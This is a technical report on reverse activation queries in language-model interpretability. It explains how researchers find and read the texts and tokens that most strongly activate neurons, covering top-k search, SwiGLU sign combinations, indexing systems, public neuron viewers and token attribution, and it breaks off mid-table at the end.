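# Reverse activation queries: finding the tokens and n-grams that activate a neuron or a group of neurons

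## What does it mean to ask which inputs drive a neuron?

A reverse activation query is a search for the texts on which a given neuron in a language model has its highest output. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks use these searches to form a first guess about what a neuron responds to. If the twenty texts that activate a neuron most strongly all end just after the name of a month, the neuron probably has something to do with months. The term "reverse activation query" is not standard. *DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021), which describes a database system for such searches, uses the term "top-k highest queries". *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) classes the method as input-centred analysis. Elsewhere, the results are called maximum activating dataset examples.

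### From text to activation

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary ("volcanoes" may end in a separate token "es"). An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. A unigram has one token, a bigram two and a trigram three. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

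Nearly all current language models are transformers, which maintain a vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added at that position. Each layer reads from the stream through a matrix multiplication and adds its result back in. Attention layers consist of heads, which copy information from one token position to another. Feed-forward layers, usually called MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron), contain the neurons and process each position separately.

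An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of such a layer. In the older design its activation at a given position is

a = ReLU(w·x + b)

Here x is the residual-stream vector at that position, w is the neuron's vector of input weights, and b is a fixed offset. The dot product w·x multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The formulas here leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step that comes before this computation. The activation is one number per token position, large where x points the same way as w and zero where w·x falls below the threshold that b sets. The neuron then adds a·w_out to the stream, where w_out is a second learned vector. This is its only effect on the rest of the model.

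Even a transformer that is small by present standards has many neurons. The one studied in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) has a residual stream with 1,024 coordinates and 16 MLP layers of 4,096 neurons each, for a total of 65,536 neurons.

Newer models mostly use gated neurons. Llama and OLMo, two families of models with public weights, have a variant called SwiGLU, in which every neuron has two input vectors instead of one:

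a = Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x), with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative z. The first factor is the gate value and the second is the input value. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, but a gated neuron can output a large negative number. For example, a gate value of 2 before Swish and an input value of −3 give an activation of about −5.3. The two factors have four possible sign combinations, and a positive activation can come from two positive factors or two negative ones.

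Some papers use "neuron" more broadly. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies it to any single output dimension of any component, so that one layer block of BERT base, an early transformer, has 768 neurons. In this report, "neuron" means an MLP neuron unless otherwise stated.

### Turning the question round

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) arrange a model's activations over a body of text in a matrix, with a row for each token position and a column for each neuron. The forward question is which neurons fire on a given text, and we answer it by reading the rows for that text. The answer tends to be long, since a typical input in the model Geva and colleagues studied activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. The reverse question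 is which inputs activate a given neuron, and we answer it by sorting that neuron's column.

More exactly, let a_j(i, t) be the activation of neuron j at token position t of text i. A top-k query for neuron j returns a set T of k pairs (i, t) such that

a_j(i, t) ≥ a_j(i′, t′) for every (i, t) in T and every (i′, t′) outside T

It is common to list each text only once, as Gerstner and Schütze do, so that a single repetitive document cannot fill the list. The query then ranks texts by the neuron's highest activation at any position. He et al. give a definition that covers both single neurons and groups. The user supplies a function that combines the neurons' activations into one score, which must never decrease when one of the activations increases. In their image examples, each neuron has one activation per input, but in a text it has one per token, so the answer must include the position.

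A different search starts with a concept and finds neurons that respond to it. Sajjad and colleagues call this "neuron search" and the reverse query "concept search". To find the neurons for past-tense verbs, someone must first choose that concept and then label the verbs in the corpus. A reverse query needs no labels and can turn up patterns that nobody had thought of, but a person or another model has to read the texts it returns and work out what they have in common.

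The position t marks where the neuron fires, and it is tempting to take the token there as the reason. Often it is only part of the reason. The neuron reads x, and by the time x reaches it, attention heads have added information from earlier positions. Elhage and colleagues write this out for a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer. For a single neuron, without the offset b, their expression comes to

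w·x_t = w·e_t + Σ_h Σ_(u≤t) A_h(t, u) · (w·W_h·e_u)

where e_u is the embedding of the token at position u, A_h(t, u) is the weight that head h at position t gives to position u, and W_h is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. The first term depends on the present token alone. It amounts to a fixed list with one number for each entry in the vocabulary, by which that token pushes the neuron up or down. The remaining terms let every earlier token push as well, in proportion to the attention it receives. In a deeper model the nonlinear MLP layers in between rule out so clean a sum, but the dependence on earlier tokens remains.

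For this reason Geva and colleagues computed activations for prefixes. The sentence "I love dogs" gives three inputs, "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". To test how much the end of a prefix matters, they took the 50 prefixes that most activated each of 1,600 randomly chosen neurons, deleted the first token, the last token or a random one, and measured the change in activation. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, though its effect was smaller in the upper layers than in the lower ones. A query therefore returns a context that stops at t, and finding out which of its tokens raised the activation takes further work.

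### Why neurons, and why not only neurons

The same search would work on any number inside the model, including a single coordinate of the residual stream. The argument for preferring neurons is that the residual stream's axes are arbitrary. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so we could rotate the whole stream, adjust those matrices to match, and get a model that behaves exactly the same. Coordinate 17 would then hold a different quantity.

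MLP activations cannot be rotated freely without changing the computation, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have sums of (1, −1) before ReLU. Applying ReLU directly gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the individual axes matter to the computation. Elhage and colleagues say that such activations have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes meaningful properties more likely to line up with single neurons.

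The contrast between neurons and the coordinates of the residual stream is less sharp in trained models than in theory. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the stream's coordinates are not arbitrary, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that normalizes each dimension separately. The architecture also only encourages features to align with neurons and does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues had expected neurons to be tractable but found most of them hard to form hypotheses about. The exceptions were about 5 per cent of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

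One obstacle is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate for several unrelated kinds of input. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, attribute this to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. A feature here is any property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is a legal contract". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains that when there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron.

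Suppose two neurons store three features. Feature A raises neuron 1, feature B raises neuron 2, and feature C raises both, always by one unit. The top examples for neuron 1 will mix A texts with C texts, so the neuron will seem to have two unrelated meanings. If we instead score each text by the sum of the two activations, C texts get 2 and the others get 1, so C texts rank first. This method fails when A and B occur in the same text, because the activations are then identical to those for C. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at a time, a condition known as sparsity.

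The sum in that example is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons or of residual-stream coordinates. One can query a direction just like a neuron, by putting the weighted sum in place of a_j. The difficulty is finding useful weights, and one way to do this is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active units out of many thousands. Each unit corresponds to a learned direction, called an SAE feature. A feature's activation is ReLU(w_enc·x + b_enc), the same form as an ordinary neuron's, so everything said above about queries also applies to SAE features.

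SAE features have not necessarily made neurons obsolete as objects of study. Ye and colleagues compared the two in five models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEBench, which tests how interpretable and separable such units are. The scores were similar on all eight metrics, with SAEs slightly ahead on some and neurons on others. Neurons also need no extra training and are part of the model itself, whereas an SAE may introduce features that the model does not have.

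### The first searches over n-grams

The method is older than the transformer. *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom, 2014) trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Each of the 288 detectors in the network's first layer took seven consecutive words as input. The paper ranked every 7-gram in the validation and test sets by how strongly it activated each detector, and listed the top five for four of the detectors. One list contained praise, another abuse, a third phrases built around "not" or "n't", and the fourth phrases with "too". Other detectors responded to constructions such as "as...as".

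Because the window was seven words wide, the 7-gram was the detector's entire input. In a transformer, text outside an n-gram can also affect a neuron's activation. Even with the whole input visible, a single example revealed little about what a seven-word detector responded to. A phrase that calls a film "too dull and pretentious" appears in the top five for both the negative detector and the "too" detector, and only the other four phrases in each list distinguish the two.

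Geva and colleagues applied the idea to transformer neurons. They treated an MLP layer as a memory in which each neuron's w is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its w_out is the value the layer adds when the key matches. To test whether the keys match such patterns, they sampled ten neurons from each of the 16 layers and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the model's training set. Graduate students then examined the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly and recorded any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

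The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and between 65 and 80 per cent of the prefixes fitted some pattern. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, often just a shared last word, such as "substitutes" for one neuron in the first layer. From layer 10 upwards they mostly concerned topic or meaning. For example, one neuron in layer 16 had prefixes about television shows that shared no wording. A pattern had to appear in only three of a neuron's 25 prefixes, which is a lenient bar, and only one annotator saw each neuron. The result is good evidence that a neuron's strongest inputs share something recognizable, but much weaker evidence that the neuron responds only to that.

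### What activates a neuron and what the neuron does

A reverse query concerns a neuron's input weights, w (or w_gate and w_in). The neuron's effect on the model's prediction depends on its output weights, w_out. Multiplying w_out by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token, gives a rough estimate of which tokens' scores the neuron raises most. In the last MLP layer, the step from activation to scores is close to linear. When the neuron is in an earlier layer, later layers can transform its output before it reaches the unembedding.

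A neuron that fires on "once" does not necessarily promote the words that usually follow "once". Geva and colleagues tested this for every neuron in their model by comparing the token that w_out promotes most with the token that actually came next in the neuron's strongest prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, which is low but thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004 per cent. An exact match on one token is a strict test, and neurons in a layer also combine their effects. In at least 68 per cent of inputs, a layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any of its neurons.

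Gerstner and Schütze give an example from the final layer of OLMo-7B, where a neuron's effect on the output is easy to read. The w_out of neuron 9634 lies close to the direction that raises the score of "again". In their corpus of about 20 million tokens, the neuron activates most strongly on the word "door" just before "often", and next most strongly on the end of "volcanoes" just before "body". They found no obvious pattern in these examples, let alone one related to "again".

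## How is a corpus searched for a neuron's strongest inputs?

A neuron's activations are easy to sort, but computing them requires running the model on every text in the corpus. The same run produces the activations of all the neurons, so researchers usually build lists of strongest inputs for the whole model at once. The full matrix of activations is too large to store, so the search has to select the strongest inputs while the model runs and discard the rest.

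### One pass through the corpus

The researcher first chooses a corpus, splits it into tokens and cuts documents that exceed a set length. The search itself then takes only a few lines:

```
for each neuron j: top[j] = empty list
for each batch of texts:
    run the model; a[i, t, j] = activation of neuron j at position t of text i
    for each text i in the batch and each neuron j:
        p = the position t at which a[i, t, j] is highest
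        if top[j] has fewer than k entries, or a[i, p, j] > lowest value in top[j]:
            add (a[i, p, j], i, p) to top[j]
            if top[j] now has k + 1 entries: remove the lowest
    delete a
for each neuron j and each entry (value, i, p) in top[j]:
    show text i around position p
```

Texts in a batch differ in length, so the software pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens, which the search for the peak activation must skip. The software can delete the activations after each batch because the lowest value in a full list of the k best texts never falls, so a text that doesn't make the list now wouldn't make it later. Two machines can also search half the corpus each and merge their lists, since any text among the k best overall is also among the k best in its half.

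Most texts need only one comparison per neuron. If the texts arrive in random order, the nth text enters a neuron's list of its k strongest texts with probability k/n once n exceeds k. Over N texts, the list changes roughly k·(1 + ln(N/k)) times. For k = 16 and N = 45,734, the values Gerstner and Schütze used for GLUScope, that is about 143 changes.

Each entry in the list holds an activation, a text number and a position. GLUScope shows the text up to two tokens past the peak. These later tokens cannot have affected the activation, which depends only on the current and earlier tokens, but they show which word came next, and the neuron may have helped to predict it. Tools usually also colour the other tokens by their activations. The list does not contain those values, but running the model again on 16 texts recovers them quickly.

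### What the lists save

OLMo-7B, the model behind GLUScope, has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 in total. On 20 million tokens these produce

352,256 × 20,000,000 ≈ 7.0 × 10¹² activations

At two bytes each, they would fill about 14 terabytes. Lists of the top 16 texts need

352,256 × 16 = 5,636,096 entries

At 12 bytes per entry, the lists take up about 68 megabytes, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. They stay the same size as the corpus grows, whereas the full matrix gets larger with every token.

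Computing time does not shrink in the same way, because the model still has to process every token. Gerstner and Schütze needed about five days on a single A100 GPU, at about 46 tokens per second. That is slow for a model of this size, and they say better code could probably speed it up.

### Choosing and cutting the texts

A search can only return text that the corpus contains, and the choice of corpus can even change what a neuron appears to mean. Gerstner and Schütze took a random sample of Dolma, the public corpus that OLMo's developers used for training, so their texts resemble what the model learned from. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model first trained on web text, so they combined a million chatbot conversations (the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset) with 10 billion tokens of web pages from FineWeb. Web pages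 alone might contain no strong example for a neuron that responds to the way people phrase requests to a chatbot.

The list of a neuron's strongest texts depends heavily on the size of the corpus. If we double the corpus with new texts from the same source, each of the 16 strongest texts is equally likely to come from either half, so on average eight of the original 16 drop out. With a corpus 500 times as large, we would expect almost none of them to remain. The new texts may still show the same pattern at higher activations, and checking whether they do is a useful test of an interpretation.

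Limits on text length affect which inputs the search can find. Gerstner and Schütze kept at most the first 1,024 tokens of each document, so nothing from later in a long document can appear in the list. Choi and colleagues used 95 tokens, of which 30 were a fixed preamble that comes before a user's first message to Llama. The other 65 came from the start of a conversation or from a random place in a web page. Random passages can come from any part of a document, but they often start mid-sentence. Short texts are quicker to read, and the same amount of computing covers more of them, but a 65-token passage is too short to reveal that a neuron responds to, say, a name's return after 300 words.

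Listing each text only once hides how often the neuron fired within it. A text with a single spike gets the same entry as one with a hundred activations of nearly the same height. The rule also doesn't remove duplicate texts. If the same licence agreement appears on twelve websites, it counts as twelve texts and can fill most of a list of 16.

The first token needs special care because many programs put a special marker at the start of every text. Gerstner and Schütze used the end-of-sequence token. They note that adding a marker is standard in TransformerLens, a library for studying model internals, but not in Hugging Face's widely used software, so the same sentence can give different activations in the two. Because the model processes text from left to right, a neuron's activation on the opening marker is the same for every text. If that activation is higher than the neuron's activation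 on any ordinary word, every text peaks at position 1 with the same value, and the "top" 16 texts are arbitrary. The same can happen anywhere in a shared preamble like the one Choi and colleagues used. Excluding the shared positions from the search for the peak solves the problem but hides neurons that do respond to special tokens. Choi and colleagues found 109 neurons for which at least one proposed description mentioned such a token.

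### Highest, lowest and in between

Only the highest activations are worth listing for a ReLU neuron, but the lowest also matter for a gated neuron, because a large negative activation affects the model as much as a positive one of the same size. Choi and colleagues therefore kept separate lists of the most positive and most negative activations for every neuron. In one of their examples, the most negative activations came from texts about the Pacific Northwest, such as Puget Sound and new homes in Kent, Washington. The most positive ones came from mentions of the eastern Sierra, the phrase "brews from the east coast" and a timestamp in US Eastern time. A reader with only the positive list would probably call it a neuron for the word "east" and miss the contrast between the coasts.

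Both lists still omit nearly all of a neuron's activations. If a neuron activates on 1 per cent of 20 million tokens, it does so 200,000 times, and a top-16 list shows fewer than one in ten thousand of these. Choi and colleagues sometimes saw model behaviour that depended on activations well below the highest, which their descriptions might not cover. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues say in *Beyond Top Activations* that studies with paid annotators typically check interpretations on only the highest-activating inputs, and that this makes the results unreliable.

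Sampling a neuron's whole range of activations takes little extra computation. While the model runs, the program can keep a random sample of each neuron's activations and their positions. Sorting this sample by value gives approximate quantiles, the levels below which a given share of the activations falls. The program can then show a few texts from each band, such as the middle of the range or just below the top 1 per cent. A pattern that holds in every band describes the neuron much better than one that appears only among the strongest activations.

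### Neuron 31.9634

For gated neurons, even lists of both the highest and the lowest activations can miss the clearest pattern. One example is the neuron in OLMo's final layer whose activation is highest on "door" and "volcanoes". Gerstner and Schütze label it 31.9634, meaning neuron 9634 in layer 31 (counting from zero). Its input vectors, w_gate and w_in, both point away from "again", the word that its w_out promotes.

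Since w_gate and w_in are very similar, the gate value and the input value should usually have the same sign, making their product positive. Gerstner and Schütze tested this by recording the activations separately for each of the four sign combinations, on 45,734 texts with k = 16. In 67.7 per cent of cases, however, the gate value was positive and the input value negative.

| Gate value | Input value | Activation | Share of cases | Strongest examples |
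|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, up to 3.48 | about 15% together with the negative/positive case | no obvious pattern |
| positive | negative | negative, down to −5.12 | 67.7% | the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | positive | negative | see first row | no obvious pattern |
| negative | negative | positive, up to 1.58 | 17.34% | "again" is the next token or a plausible one, often after "once" |

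The link to "again" appears only when the gate value and the input value are both negative. In these cases "again" already ranks high among the model's next-word candidates, so the residual stream points partly towards "again". Both input vectors point away from "again", which makes both dot products negative. Swish turns the negative gate value into a small negative number, and multiplying it by the negative input value gives a small positive activation. The neuron then adds a small positive multiple of w_out to the stream, which strengthens the existing prediction.

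A list of the largest positive activations would never show this, because the positive/positive cases reach 3.48 and would fill the list before it got down to 1.58. A list of the most negative ones would contain only the adverbs. Ranking by activation alone puts cases with a negative gate at a disadvantage in every SwiGLU neuron, because Swish never falls below about −0.28. With a negative gate value, the activation can be at most 0.28 times the size of the input value, so an activation of 1.58 requires an input value of −5.7 or lower. With a gate value of +2, an input value of the same size would give an activation of about 10.

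Ranking within each sign combination removes that disadvantage. GLUScope keeps separate lists for four quantities (the gate value, its Swish, the input value and the final activation) in each of the four combinations. That makes 16 lists of 16 entries per neuron, or about 90 million entries for the model, which take up only around a gigabyte. Using the counts for each combination, Gerstner and Schütze also found that, across neurons, the more closely w_in points in the same direction as w_out, the less often the gate value is positive.

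Neuron 31.9634 shows that a standard search can miss a neuron's most interpretable behaviour, but how often this happens is unknown. Gerstner and Schütze found this neuron through its weights, which already pointed to "again", and their website shows only a few selected neurons.

### Averaging over each vocabulary token

Another kind of reverse activation query groups the inputs before ranking them. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017), in *ACTIVIS*, built such a tool at Facebook after its engineers told them that inspecting texts one by one was tedious. Users could define a subset, for example all questions that begin with "What is", and see how the neurons responded to it as a whole. Applied to single tokens, the idea gives an average activation for each entry v in the vocabulary:

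m_j(v) = (1/n_v) · Σ a_j(i, t), summed over all positions (i, t) that hold token v

where n_v is the number of times v occurs in the corpus. Sorting m_j gives the tokens on which neuron j is most active on average. The program needs only a running sum for each neuron and token, plus one count per token. For OLMo's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, that means about 18 billion sums, far more than the top-16 lists but 400 times fewer than the full matrix.

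The two queries can give different results. Suppose a neuron reaches 4 on every "Tuesday" and 9 on "bank" in a handful of texts about river floods, but stays at zero on every other "bank". The top-activating examples will all come from the flood texts, while ranking tokens by average activation will put "Tuesday" first and "bank" near the bottom. A good description of the neuron should include both the rare strong response to "bank" and the common moderate response to "Tuesday".

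Averages also have weaknesses. A token that occurs only twice in the corpus can top the ranking by chance, so it makes sense to require a minimum count. For gated neurons, positive and negative activations on the same token can cancel out, so the two signs need separate averages. Averaging also discards context. If a neuron fires on "York" only after "New", the average for "York" will be moderate and won't show the dependence on "New".

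### Queries that nobody planned for

A stored list ranks texts only by the quantity chosen before the pass over the corpus began. A researcher who later wants the texts that maximize the sum of three neurons' activations cannot get them from the three neurons' lists, because a text that ranks 40th for each neuron may rank first for the sum. The obvious alternatives are to store every activation or to run the model on the whole corpus again.

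He and colleagues measured both options on ResNet50, an image-recognition network, with 10,000 images. Storing all the activations took 1.35 terabytes. Recomputing them for a query on a late layer took 121.6 seconds, including 121.4 seconds to run the network. Ranking the results faster would therefore save almost no time, so the only way to make the query much faster is to run the network on fewer inputs.

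The database system DeepEverest searches for a neuron's strongest inputs with an index that records roughly where each input ranks for each neuron. To build the index, it runs the network once on all inputs, sorts the inputs by activation for each neuron, and divides each sorted list into partitions with equal numbers of inputs. It can then discard the exact activations, keeping only a partition number for each neuron and input, plus the lowest and highest activation in each partition. With 64 partitions, each partition number takes 6 bits, compared with 32 for an activation.

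Suppose a user wants the input with the highest summed activation for neurons A and B. DeepEverest runs the network on the inputs in A's top partition and B's top partition and computes their exact sums. Suppose the highest is 10. In the index, the next partition's activations are at most 4 for A and 3 for B, so any input the system has not yet run can reach at most 7. The search can stop with an exact answer. If the highest sum were 6, the system would have to run the next partitions too.

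DeepEverest also stores the exact values of each neuron's highest activations, for 46 of the 10,000 images in one test and 74 in the other. This is very similar to the running list described earlier. The list alone would be enough for single neurons and a fixed k, and the partitions are useful when users choose groups of neurons at query time.

With less than 20 per cent of the full storage, DeepEverest answered top-20 queries 2.67 to 62.8 times faster than recomputing on ResNet50, and 1.65 to 31.1 times faster on VGG16, another image network. Larger groups of neurons benefit less because it is harder to rule out an image without running the network on it. This was measured on a related query, which looks for the images most similar to a given one. For a middle layer of VGG16 with 64 partitions, DeepEverest had to run the network on 159 of the 10,000 images for one neuron, 727 for three and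 3,515 for ten.

DeepEverest can delay building a layer's index, which requires a full pass, until someone first queries that layer. In simulated sessions of 1,000 queries, this version was the fastest overall when users kept returning to the same layers. When the layers were chosen at random, it was slightly behind the best alternative for the first 200 to 300 queries and ahead after 400.

He and colleagues tested only image networks. Text is harder to index because each neuron has an activation at every token position. For OLMo's 20 million tokens, storing a 6-bit partition number for each neuron at every position would take about 5.3 terabytes. Storing only each neuron's peak in each text would take about 12 gigabytes. The stopping rule would still hold, since the score at any position cannot exceed the score computed from the text's peaks. But two neurons may peak at different positions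 in the same text, so the bounds would be looser and the system would have to run more texts before stopping.

### What the public tools record

Most people who want a neuron's top examples look them up on a website instead of searching a corpus themselves, so what they find depends on what the site's builders chose to save.

Neuroscope, which Neel Nanda published in 2022, is the oldest of the language-model tools compared here. It gives each neuron a page of top-activating examples, for a range of models. Gerstner and Schütze, who modelled GLUScope on it, say that it offers little other information and does not cover newer models.

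OpenAI's neuron viewer followed in 2023, alongside *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues), which used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. For every neuron, OpenAI released top-activating texts, random samples from several quantiles, a completely random sample and some basic statistics, according to the data guide reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. A later version of the viewer also shows the tokens that best match the neuron's input and output weights, and a list of related neurons.

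Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, with data from OpenAI and Neuroscope, according to the site's *The Residual Stream*. It has since become mainly a site for SAE features. Its home page lists SAEs for models as recent as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. A typical feature page gives an explanation, the next tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers most, and the activation density, the share of tokens on which the feature is active. The page for one feature, about descriptions and analyses, gives a density of 0.312 per cent but has no example texts.

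Transluce, a research laboratory, published the database that Choi and colleagues built. It covers all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate examples and descriptions for the positive and negative sides of each neuron. A language model wrote each description from 10 to 20 top-activating examples, at a cost of about 4.6 cents per neuron.

| Tool | Covers | Example texts | Other records |
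|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscope | neurons of older models | highest activations | little else |
| OpenAI's neuron viewer | neurons of GPT-2 models | highest, several quantiles, random | explanations, statistics, tokens matching the weights |
| Neuronpedia | mostly SAE features, many models | activating texts, missing for some features | explanations, affected next tokens, density, similar features |
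| Transluce's database | all neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | highest and lowest, separately | a description and score for each side |
| GLUScope | selected neurons of OLMo-7B | strongest in each sign combination | frequency, average and extremes for each combination |

Of these tools, only GLUScope would reveal the "again" pattern in a neuron like 31.9634. Transluce's two lists would show the positive and negative extremes but mix the sign combinations within each list. OpenAI's quantile samples might include a few of the relevant texts but wouldn't mark them as a separate group. However, GLUScope shows no samples from the middle of the range, so a neuron with an ordinary moderate response could look stranger than it is.

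Shortening the examples can also remove context that a feature depends on. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* describes a method of generating explanations in which a language model is given 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token itself and the ten next tokens that the feature promotes most. If the feature depends on a word 50 tokens earlier, the model's input doesn't include that word. Neuronpedia also lets users test a feature on their own text because, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, maximum activating examples can be misleading.

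## Which tokens in a top example make the neuron fire?

The colours on a top example show where the neuron fired, but not which tokens made it fire. A word twenty tokens before the peak may have been needed to make the neuron fire and still have no colour, because the neuron's activation on that word was zero.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found this problem in a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much like tokens. The patches where one SAE feature was most active suggested that it detected open mouths, but its activation also depended on eyes and a nose. When they inserted patches to see which ones restored a feature's activation, those chosen by tracing causes did better than those with the highest activations.

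A token attribution is a score for how much a token contributes to the neuron's activation at position t. Researchers get these scores by shortening the text, deleting or replacing one token at a time, or computing gradients. These methods often disagree in a transformer. To see why, it helps to start with an older kind of network in which they all agree.

### Exact scores in a convolutional network

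Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained networks to tell positive reviews from negative ones, much as Kalchbrenner and colleagues had done. Each detector, or filter, sees a window of two, three or four words and has a separate weight vector for each slot in the window. For a three-word window with word vectors e_1, e_2 and e_3, its score is

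score = f_1·e_1 + f_2·e_2 + f_3·e_3

Jacovi and colleagues call the list of these terms the slot activation vector. One filter gives "still working perfect" a score of 6.42, the sum of 1.58 for "still", 1.22 for "working" and 3.62 for "perfect". Changing one word changes only that word's term.

The network keeps only each filter's highest-scoring n-gram from a review, so a filter for praise returns an n-gram even when the review contains no praise. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish deliberate n-grams, which score high enough to matter for the classification, from accidental ones, which are kept only because nothing else in the review scored higher.

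To separate the two, they first noted which class, positive or negative, each filter's output favours. They then took the reviews that scored above a given value on that filter and measured purity, the share for which the network predicted the same class. They set each filter's threshold at the lowest score with a purity of 0.75. On film reviews, replacing every score below its threshold with zero removed about 44 per cent of the retained scores and slightly improved the network's performance. Without the thresholds, nearly half of the n-grams in a list of those the filters picked out would therefore have been noise. For one filter, the threshold removed 99.99 per cent of its scores.

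Slot activation vectors also separate different kinds of n-gram within one filter. Jacovi and colleagues clustered the vectors of the n-grams that passed the threshold. For one filter trained on Yelp reviews, 83 per cent fell into a cluster with phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "also well worth", in which the last word contributes most. The other 17 per cent began with phrases like "go wrong", and their first two words contribute nearly all of the score. The filter associates "go wrong" with praise because Yelp reviewers mostly write "can't go wrong". Total scores don't distinguish the two clusters, since "was super intriguing" scores 10.01 and "go wrong bringing" scores 9.90.

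A filter's activation can depend on the absence of certain words. In a filter trained on electronics reviews, "is extremely useful" scores 9.50, while "is not useful" scores only 2.86 because "not" contributes −3.40 in the second slot. Jacovi and colleagues found such negative n-grams by searching for low-scoring n-grams that differ from a high-scoring one by a single word. A list of top examples cannot reveal them, because having "not" in that slot moves a text down the ranking.

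### Why a transformer has no exact sum

In a transformer, the contributions of the different tokens depend on each other, so removing one token changes what the others contribute.

Attention is one source of this dependence. The weights a head gives to the tokens it attends to always sum to 1. Suppose a head responds to French place names and a text contains both "Paris" and "Lyon", each with a weight of 0.5. If we delete "Lyon", the weight on "Paris" rises to 1, so the contribution of "Paris" doubles.

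Normalization has a similar effect. In simplified form, it divides the residual-stream vector by its length before the neuron reads it. Suppose one token adds (3, 0) to the stream, another adds (0, 4), and the neuron reads only the first coordinate. The combined vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the neuron receives 3/5 = 0.6. Without the second token, it would receive 3/3 = 1. Deleting the second token therefore raises the neuron's input by two thirds, even though that token adds nothing in the direction the neuron reads.

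The MLP layers in between add thresholds, so a token may have no effect alone but push an earlier neuron past its threshold when another token is present. Relevance propagation, an older family of methods, starts from the output and divides each value among its inputs, layer by layer. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) adapted the method to transformers, but had to use linear approximations for attention's softmax and for normalization.

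### Two words that only work together

Even a single neuron can make the idea of separate contributions break down. Suppose a neuron's activation on the second word of a bigram is

a = ReLU(2·[social] + 3·[security] − 4)

where a bracket equals 1 if the word is present and 0 if a neutral word stands in its place. "Social security" gives 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. "Social" alone gives −2 and "security" alone gives −1, and ReLU turns both into 0. Neurons that behave roughly like this exist. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched for neurons that respond to compounds such as "social security" but not to bigrams containing only one of the two words, and found many that separate them almost perfectly.

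Deleting either "social" or "security" alone lowers the activation from 1 to 0, so each word has a deletion score of 1. We cannot read these scores as shares of the activation, because they add up to 2 and the activation was only 1.

To see whether two words work together, we need all four combinations. Let X be "social", Y "security", Z a neutral replacement for X, and W a neutral replacement for Y. The interaction is

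f(XY) − f(XW) − f(ZY) + f(ZW) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

The effect of "social" is f(XY) − f(ZY) = 1 when "security" is present and f(XW) − f(ZW) = 0 when it is not. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, so it is zero if the two words' effects simply add. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, derive this formula as a version of the mixed partial derivative for inputs that are either present or absent.

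Before ReLU, the same calculation gives 1 − (−2) − (−1) + (−4) = 0. The weights treat the words separately, and the threshold alone creates the interaction. In a gated neuron, multiplication can do the same without a threshold. Ignoring Swish, let X and Y contribute g_X and g_Y to the gate value and i_X and i_Y to the input value. Then

(g_X + g_Y)(i_X + i_Y) = g_X·i_X + g_Y·i_Y + (g_X·i_Y + g_Y·i_X)

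and the part in brackets is the interaction. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) uses this fact to argue that MLP layers with gates but no Swish are easier to analyse, because everything they compute breaks down into pairs of inputs.

Deletion scores fail in the opposite way when two tokens are redundant. Suppose a neuron reads the French place-name head and outputs 1 whenever the head's weights on French place names add up to 1. If the text contains both "Paris" and "Lyon", deleting either one moves all of the weight to the other, so the activation stays at 1. Both names get a deletion score of zero, even though deleting both would reduce the activation to 0. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

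| | Both tokens needed | Either token is enough |
|---|---|---|
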